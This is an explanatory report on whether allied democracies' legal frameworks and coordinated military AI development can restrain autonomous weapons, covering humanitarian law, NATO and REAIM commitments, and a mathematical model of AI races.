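# Allied democracies and autonomous weapons: can shared legal frameworks restrain them?

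## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what law already applies to it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots. Militaries have had a few of them for decades, mostly for use against radars and incoming missiles, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have widened the range of targets that a machine can recognise by itself. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need new rules. Meanwhile, the United States and its democratic allies have adopted common principles for military AI, and some people propose that these states should develop it together under the rule of law. Such arrangements might reduce the danger from autonomous weapons, move it elsewhere, or change little. Assessing them requires knowing which weapons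 are in question and what the law already demands of the people who use them.

### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Pentagon. Its Directive 3000.09, an internal order on autonomy in weapons, sorts systems by the human operator's role rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone that dates from the early 1990s, is one of the clearest examples of an autonomous weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how it works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, scans for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it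 breaks off. People chose the type of target, built the library and set how close a match had to be, but nobody chose the particular radar. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off a strike. The Pentagon definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) includes "operator-supervised" weapons that can select and engage targets without further input.

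A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that loiters over an area before it strikes, fit this description. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an operator flew the weapon and picked the target, then onboard guidance took over for the final dive and could complete it even if the radio link failed.

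A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It does not fire weapons itself. The Maven Smart System, which the US military and NATO both use, combines satellite images and other data and flags possible targets for staff to examine. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so software that draws up a target list can fall outside it, no matter how little time a person spends reviewing each entry.

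The boundary between the first two classes is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius, which can recognise and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in, which would make it an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator must approve each engagement, which makes the same drone semi-autonomous. The classification depends on whether the software requires a person's consent and whether standing procedure tells the crew to keep it that way, and a military could change either one without building a new weapon.

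Diplomats in Geneva have tried to close this gap. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to an automatic UN transcript of the session. On that reading, an Altius set to ask for consent would arguably still count if the crew could switch the setting off.

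In den Bosch also dealt with groups of targets. The description covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a whole class, such as tanks, but not one sent against a particular formation that military staff have identified. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks, it is hard to say that a person selected them.

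Outsiders may be unable to tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

Governments also disagree about how much human involvement to require. Many states and campaigners want *meaningful human control*, under which a person must understand and be able to limit each use of force. The United States requires only *appropriate levels of human judgment*. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. A commander can meet the US standard by deciding when, where and why to send a weapon, while leaving the machine to choose the individual target.

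### One attack under the existing law

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to them as to any other weapon. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Most American allies have joined the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye have not. The United States does accept the basic rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

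Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar that moves around the edge of a town, and sends a munition like the Harpy to circle the district for two hours.

*Distinction* requires the commander to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. An air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so it is an easy target to classify. Vehicles that have carried soldiers are harder to classify because their status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, gives the example of a civilian bus that moves troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A target profile that correctly included the bus while it moved troops would be wrong once it returned to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*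 (2026) therefore recommends that states use autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a radar may be disproportionate if it is next to a clinic, but not if it is in an empty field. The commander does not know at launch which situation the munition will encounter, and the munition cannot recognize a clinic because its library contains only radar signatures.

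*Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose a weapon, place and time that will spare civilians. The commander could shrink the search area, shorten the flight or send a piloted aircraft instead. The attacker must also call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. If the munition is already circling out of contact, only the munition itself can call off the strike.

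Lawyers disagree about whether anybody can complete these checks before launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. Sari argues that the last task can only happen after launch, because until then there is no particular object to confirm. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that this person must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. Sari replies that if machines may never make a legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

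For present weapons, the two positions lead to similar restrictions. The ICRC would have the commander narrow the area and the time until any radar found there could lawfully be struck. Sari considers three options. An operator could take back control, which slows the attack. The machine could make the judgment itself, though for proportionality this is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or the weapon could be programmed to break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk. Under either position, a munition like this one is of limited use beside a town. The difference would begin to matter if machines became good enough at such judgments, since Sari would in principle let them make the assessment and the ICRC would not.

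### Who answers when it goes wrong

If the munition destroys the clinic in breach of these rules, the state that launched it is responsible under international law and owes reparation. The state is responsible even if no individual is found guilty, and a faulty sensor does not in itself excuse it.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Courts developed the doctrine for human subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to show that the commander's own decision to launch it was criminal, which generally means proving a guilty state of mind and not just a bad outcome. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander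 who approved the original target could be held liable at all. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW experts' December draft, affirms that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would have states operate these weapons within a responsible human chain of command. It does not settle how a prosecutor would prove that someone in that chain had failed in their duty.

Decision-support systems raise a similar doubt, even though a human makes the decision. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that when AI takes part in value judgments, legal and moral responsibility may no longer fall on the same person.

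### Treaties, laws, directives and declarations

The rules on military AI come in several legal forms, and the form determines who can do anything about a breach.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. If one breaks it, the others can protest, retaliate within the law or, where a court has jurisdiction, sue, but no international police force can make that state comply. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

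A domestic law binds one country's government, and that country's courts and legislature can enforce it. On autonomous weapons, the US Congress has mainly used its power to obtain information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and disclose any waiver it grants under the directive.

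The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is weaker in law, though it may matter more from day to day. It applies to the department's own organisations and to the design, testing and use of their weapons. Superiors enforce it through orders and discipline, but they can also rewrite it, and the deputy secretary may waive its senior-level review in a case of "urgent military need". An ally has no standing to complain if the department breaches, rewrites or waives any of it.

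A political declaration creates no legal duty. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. If one of them ignores it, the others can only object in public or become less willing to cooperate.

### The allies and their institutions

NATO is a military alliance of 32 North American and European states that have promised to defend one another. The European Union (EU) can make laws that bind its 27 members, though defence remains largely a national matter. AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021. It covers submarines and advanced technologies, including AI and autonomy. The international REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, produce non-binding texts.

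"Democratic allies" means the democracies in NATO and the EU, together with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The label is loose, since Austria and Ireland belong to the EU but to no military alliance. These states also don't share a policy. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were among seven countries that proposed negotiations on binding rules, and that activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. Türkiye, a NATO member, had told the expert group in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

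### What it would mean to restrain these weapons

People who speak of restraining autonomous weapons may want different results. The most demanding is to stop development. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger would cover both development and use. Evidence that it had stopped development would be a programme that a government cancelled or never funded.

A framework that limits use lets a military keep the weapon but restricts where, when and against what a commander may send it. Evidence of such limits would appear in rules of engagement and the record of actual strikes. A framework might instead slow deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which can delay a programme even if they never reject a weapon. Delay has more value if testers use it to find faults than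 if the same weapon arrives unchanged a year later.

Finally, a framework can shape design, for example by requiring a means of deactivation or a control screen that operators can understand. The evidence of whether it has done so is in the weapon itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that the CCW experts' final report of September 2026 dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. A framework can do well on one of these measures and fail on the rest, so a general claim that it "works" is of little use.

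Any of these successes could also do little to reduce the overall risk. Restricting one route can move the risk to another state, firm, weapon type or legal category, which is called *displacement*. If a company refuses a contract and a less careful competitor takes it, the risk has moved to another firm. If a military adds a consent button to an autonomous drone and its operators approve every target within seconds, the drone now counts as semi-autonomous, but the people under it are hardly safer.

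Displacement occurs only when restraint among the allies helps cause a rival to field a weapon. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. If Russia would have fielded the drone anyway, the deployment would not count as displacement. Displacement may also be partial. A rival might take up a weapon that the allies have given up, but in smaller numbers or a cruder form, and the total danger would still have fallen.

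## Why might democracies develop military AI together, and would that slow a race or speed it up?

Coordinated development means allies pool research, data, testing or procurement for military AI. People who propose it usually want to stay ahead of China and Russia and to keep the resulting weapons under democratic control. These aims can conflict. A coalition that builds faster than its rivals may gain time to test its weapons properly, or it may frighten those rivals into fielding theirs sooner.

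### What the allies would share

The most ambitious proposal is the "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, meaning systems more capable than human experts in most fields. It would build these systems quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its advantage to achieve "robust military superiority", but it would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. In this plan, adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the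 Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei said little in that essay about what the coalition's own armed forces should be forbidden to do. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, but not fully autonomous weapons, because Amodei thinks democracies may need them to defend themselves. His main fear is that these weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". A conventional army needs thousands of people who might refuse an order, whereas a handful of people could command an army of drones and turn it on their own country. He therefore suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, and an international taboo under which some offensive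 uses of these weapons would be crimes against humanity. The essay does not name an institution that could enforce such limits among allies, and Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over similar limits.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress set up to advise it, had already set out a more detailed plan in its 2021 final report. One chapter, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, proposes an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded states that would do joint research, share data, agree on technical standards and coordinate export controls. Much of this work would be civilian. For the armed forces, NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* recommends common standards through NATO, more joint work among the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and a new partnership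 linking European and Indo-Pacific allies. The commissioners worried that allies who adopted AI at different speeds would struggle to fight together.

Under the NSCAI plan, restraint would come mostly from each country's own procedures. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that the Pentagon's existing reviews could keep its autonomous weapons safe and lawful. The commissioners opposed a global ban, one of the strongest restraints on offer, because states had not agreed on a definition and inspectors could not verify compliance without reading the code inside each weapon. They also expected China and Russia to make empty promises, so a ban would mainly constrain countries that obey the law. Their other objection was that allies who joined a ban without the United States would find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

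The commissioners were less dismissive of unverifiable promises about nuclear weapons. They urged Washington to seek Russian and Chinese pledges that only humans would authorise a nuclear launch, and argued that such pledges could be stabilising even if nobody could check them. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, since a government has its own strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war and fewer reasons to give up a useful battlefield drone. But the commissioners' position suggests that a promise can have some value even when it can't be verified.

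The AI Partnership for Defense, one of the bodies the commission wanted to strengthen, shares knowledge and does not develop weapons. The Pentagon launched it in September 2020 with 12 partner countries, eight of which are now in NATO, and it has since grown to 16 members. Members first met in person at the tenth meeting, in October 2024, where they worked on responsible AI through panel discussions and tabletop exercises, according to CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), a notice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. CDAO (2025) reported that in June 2025 they compared practical uses of AI, including successes and problems with autonomous missions. Such a forum can spread a good testing method from one ministry to the next, but neither notice mentions any power to inspect or block another member's weapons.

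AUKUS goes further through Pillar II, its programme for technologies other than submarines. In a trial in England in April 2023, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States operated drones and ground vehicles together, exchanged AI models and retrained some of those models during flight, according to the British Ministry of Defence. Since September 2024 the United States has also allowed much defence technology to be exported to the other two without a licence. Each government still decides under its own law and policy whether it may use a weapon, so a model that all three helped train could be acceptable to one partner but not another.

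European proposals now start from the possibility that the United States will not be a dependable partner. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), written by Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder for the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without American help. They want European governments to combine national and collective efforts to build an entire AI industry of their own. In their account, Europeans had assumed that the AI weapons they bought from the United States would comply with NATO's agreed principles. Washington now puts more weight on speed, while Europeans care more about safe, transparent and accountable use. Controlling the design of these weapons could make it easier for Europeans to enforce their priorities, but building the industry to do so would also create another large developer of military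 AI.

In September 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that NATO and Five Eyes partners could not match the scale of American resources and that his office was coaching them (The Next Web, *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*, 2026). If that gap in resources remains, coordinated development will often mean that allies adopt American systems, along with the choices American engineers and officials have built into them.

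### Whether a lead would buy time

Amodei thinks a lead in AI could be decisive because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader might pull further ahead. A country facing a swarm of advanced drones would need comparably capable AI to defend itself, and he is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack. On this view, if an autocracy gained the lead, other countries might be unable to overtake it.

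A secure lead could also improve safety, because developers with no close rival can delay deployment while testers look for faults. Without that lead, commanders may press for weapons that have had little testing. The NSCAI expected this pressure to grow as success in battle came to depend more on AI, and warned that the pressure could favour faster-reacting weapons, which leave people less time to supervise them.

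The entente would create its lead partly by denying China chips, which Amodei calls "perhaps the most important single action we can take". Amodei does not expect this to work for more than a few years, because China would eventually make its own. The coalition would also have to choose between using that time for testing and using it to extend its military advantage.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the strategy defeats itself. He thinks a Western rush to build human-level AI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. Since nobody yet knows how to control such a system, whoever finishes first loses along with everyone else. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest,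 as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and to halt the deployment of human-level AI until its makers can show that they control it. The United States and China could then harmonise their rules. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, likewise proposes that the two powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

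Tegmark's argument applies less directly to today's weapons. He classifies current military AI as "tool AI", which people can control, because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. A munition that hunts radars can kill the wrong people, but it poses no risk of taking over the world. However, the entente would use the same chips, companies and research for general AI and weapons, so a race in one would probably speed up the other.

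Amodei and Tegmark disagree most sharply about how much China's effort depends on what the democracies do. Amodei holds that China is determined to build its own chip industry whether or not Americans sell it chips. If so, the democracies would give up a lead by holding back and gain little in return. If Tegmark is right that the entente would provoke China, then each measure to extend that lead also gives China more reason to catch up.

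### A model of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, built a mathematical model that helps to separate these effects. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

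The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The capability spread μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a weak team gains little by skimping on safety, because other teams are probably too far ahead. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team with no precautions ties with the strongest possible team that takes every precaution.

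In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s. We can find s by considering what happens when one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

- The team's score rises by ε, so its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. A win of its own is worth s on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). Winning instead of a rival is therefore worth the difference, se, and the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
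- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

For the case without information, Armstrong and colleagues find that if μ is at least ne, no one gains by cutting corners even when everyone is completely safe, so the safety level s stays at its maximum of 1. In their model, the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

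With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, each team chooses s = 1/(3 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so the chance of disaster is one in three. If two of them merge and enmity stays the same, s rises to 1 and the danger disappears. If the merger alarms the remaining rival and enmity on both sides rises to e = 1, s falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to one in two. The merger leaves the danger unchanged if e rises to 0.75, so it does net harm only if it increases enmity by more than 50%.

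Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for the same example.

| What each team knows | Three teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only its own capability | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
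| Everyone's capability | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

In every row, the friendly merger reduces the danger and the hostile one increases it, but the friendly merger helps much less once teams have some information. Military powers watch one another closely and know a good deal about their own programmes, so the lower rows, where a friendly merger reduces the danger without removing it, are probably closer to reality than the top row, where it removes the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, extra competitors can even make the race safer if μ is high, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team, which has less need to take risks.

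The bottom row also bears on the claim that a lead gives a team more time. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level more than Δ below s, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the hostility between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.25, the leader can choose s = 0.5 if e is 0.5, but only 0.25 if e is 1. A coalition that doubled the hostility of the race would need to double its lead to stay as careful as before.

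This gives some support to both Amodei and Tegmark. A larger lead does allow more caution, but how a coalition gains it matters too. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI would lower enmity (e), since a country that expects a share has less to fear from losing. Chip controls and the pursuit of military superiority would probably raise it. Seen from Beijing, an "eternal 1991" may be close to e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but also building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They do not consider a merger that itself increases enmity, which is what most worries critics of the entente.

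Restricting a rival's resources may also lead it to do less work on safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model of competition between AI companies. When there are few competitors, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on safety and capability at the same time. If states behaved similarly, a China short of chips might devote fewer of them to safety. That is a big assumption, since the researchers modelled companies, not armed forces.

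### From one finish line to many weapons

In the model, the race has one winner and then ends. That fits a race to build a single transformative AI better than it fits weapons development. Armies field new weapons year after year, and the second country to field an autonomous drone can still use it to great effect. A government therefore has to keep competing even after it wins one contest, and has less reason to panic if it loses.

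The allies also may not be separate teams in the sense that the model requires. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other. Britain has little reason to skimp on safety to field a drone before Australia, so merging their programmes would remove only a mild rivalry. A merger of the United States and China would have a much larger effect in the model, but none of the coalition proposals aims at one. And if Stanley is right about resources, most allies never had a chance of coming first, so their joining an American programme would hardly change the number of serious competitors. Their skills and data might increase the coalition's lead, but the model does not include that effect.

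The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, so even a ruthless team wants to avoid one. But when a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it kills the passengers, and the army that sent it may lose nothing. That army has less incentive to be careful than the model would predict. Biological weapons come closer to the model's assumption. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that armies have rarely used them partly because they can infect the user. The risk of accidental escalation is also more evenly shared, because an unintended clash can draw both sides into a war that neither wants.

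Some safety precautions also make a weapon more effective. Commanders do not want a drone that attacks their own troops or chases decoys, so testing for those errors may sacrifice little performance. Waiting for a person to approve each target is a greater disadvantage if the enemy does not wait. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a later model of a race between two states, lets the severity of this trade-off between safety and performance vary. For weapons, it varies from one precaution to another. A race is therefore more likely to weaken human supervision and protections for civilians than to reduce testing of whether the weapon works.

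Finally, a safe project counts as a success in the model. But an autonomous weapon can work exactly as designed and still enable an unlawful attack or help a government suppress its own people, and more testing time would not reduce that danger.

### Buyers, courts and voters

Some arguments for coordinated development do not depend on winning a race. Governments that buy together can set standards that none could impose alone. A small country that asks an arms manufacturer for a reliable means of deactivation, or for access to test results, may be refused. If ten countries write the same requirement into a joint contract, the manufacturer risks losing a large order by refusing. Allies can also share trial data and the cost of test ranges. The NSCAI commissioners wanted allies to develop common standards of practice for autonomous weapons, and the coalition they proposed would have both agreed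 on standards and applied them.

A group of allied buyers can only demand standards its members agree on. If the largest buyer wants weapons quickly, its partners may have to accept a weaker standard or buy elsewhere. Europeans who assumed American products would follow NATO's principles were relying on the US government's preferences staying the same. A European buying group would have more control over what it ordered, but joint orders also lower the cost of each weapon, which could put more of them into service.

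Democracies also claim to be safer owners of these weapons because they answer to courts and voters. The claim has some merit. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so a legislator or journalist can compare the rule with what the armed forces do. The NSCAI commissioners found nothing equivalent from Russia or China in 2021. But publication helps only if somebody can act when the armed forces depart from the rule, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. Amodei, who wants to arm democracies, concedes that some of them are already losing the safeguards that stop a government from turning its army on its citizens.

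Amodei accepts that the people most likely to suffer from repression by China's Communist Party are the Chinese themselves. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that this is a strange reason to help Washington develop weapons. Amodei would answer that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but it is not obvious how better American drones would limit abuses inside China, short of war.

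Voters may not demand restraint. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, which reported two survey experiments with American respondents. Previous surveys had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons, but had asked about them without any context. Horowitz varied the circumstances, and found that respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

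The experiments measured opinions about hypothetical situations and predate the mass use of drones in Ukraine. Still, they suggest that public opposition can't be relied on to slow a race, because it weakened under the conditions a race creates. Leaders who want a new weapon can point to a rival's programme, even if they helped provoke it. But support that depends on what rivals are doing might also fall if those rivals visibly held back.

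## What have the allies promised one another?

NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, contains the principles that European buyers expected American weapons to follow. Most allies have also endorsed an American-led political declaration and at least one of the three documents from the REAIM summits. All five texts are non-binding, and only NATO's is limited to allies. Libya and Bahrain, for example, joined the American declaration, and Pakistan endorsed the latest summit document.

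### NATO's six principles

Under the 2021 strategy, NATO and its members commit to ensuring that the AI they "develop and consider for deployment" follows six principles:

- *Lawfulness*: they develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law.
- *Responsibility and accountability*: they apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and humans remain clearly responsible.
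- *Explainability and traceability*: people can understand and review the AI to an appropriate degree, and NATO or national authorities verify it.
- *Reliability*: each application has an explicit, well-defined use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness in that use throughout its life.
- *Governability*: the AI keeps to its intended function, people can interact with it appropriately, and there are ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.
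- *Bias mitigation*: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

NATO's wording on judgment is close to the American standard and much weaker than a requirement for meaningful human control. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute complained that phrases such as "appropriately understandable" needed explaining. NATO has since confirmed that the principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI. They may not cover an older weapon that only matches radar signals against a stored list, even though it is just as autonomous.

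In 2022 the allies created a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one expert. According to NATO, the board's main job is to write toolkits, including a certification standard for the process an organisation uses to build and manage its AI. Project owners inside NATO's own bodies periodically assess their own work against the principles, and those bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it. National armed forces, which own most of the alliance's weapons, may use the toolkits if they wish. The board can advise a member about a drone but has no power to delay it, and it must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

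The 2024 revision kept all six principles and added plans for an alliance-wide testing network. NATO also wants "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through the planning process in which members commit to supplying specific capabilities. The revised strategy has no equivalent measure of whether members follow the principles.

### The American declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration in February 2023 and issued the final version, which has ten measures, that November. States should have their armed forces adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. Personnel should take appropriate care, and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting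 a machine's recommendation without thinking. The other five measures mostly concern developers, who should minimise unintended bias, let the state's own defence staff audit their methods and data, give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously throughout its life and provide safeguards against failure.

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped to develop the declaration, and the army lawyer Chris Jenks explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it therefore applies to software that only draws up a target list.

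Endorsing states also promised to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, and the audit measure gives outsiders no right to see anything.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the text when Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023. By the formal launch later that month, 45 states had joined the United States, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China had not, the South China Morning Post reported. The total reached 54 by March 2024, when the endorsers held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). It rose to 58 by that November. The process stopped in 2025, after the US administration changed, according to Just Security's *The Third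 Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The promises still stand, but the endorsers no longer hold the meetings at which they were supposed to compare how well they were keeping them.

All three AUKUS partners endorsed the declaration, so they have made the same promises about the AI they develop together, but they do not share a single set of rules. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an Australian Army collection edited by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, points out that joint work brings together different legal requirements and different standards for showing that a system is safe to use. The partners must also decide which of them is responsible for a system they all helped build.

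### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which include companies and academics as well as governments. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, 57 states agreed on a Call to Action. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. China and the United States both accepted it, perhaps because it demanded so little. Most of its 25 points recognise a problem or invite further discussion (REAIM, 2023). One point is that armies that adopt AI too late may be at a disadvantage, while those that adopt it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

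The Blueprint for Action, from the 2024 summit in Seoul, has more substance. It calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force" (REAIM, 2024). The phrase includes both the American term, "judgement", and the campaigners' term, "control". In *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporters at the close. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, put the figure at 63 and add that China, India and Israel attended but declined to join. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

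China objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that the United States had removed similar language from its own declaration before the final version. The 2026 summit document also omits it. The NSCAI commissioners had thought a nuclear pledge worth having even if nobody could verify it, but of these five texts, only the Blueprint contains one.

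The 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, was meant to turn principles into procedures. In the resulting Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) invites states to conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. Personnel should have a structured period to learn a system before using it in operations. States should write testing requirements into procurement, and decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. Some of the other advice is softer, such as that states "consider" risk assessments before deployment and share information "where consistent with national security".

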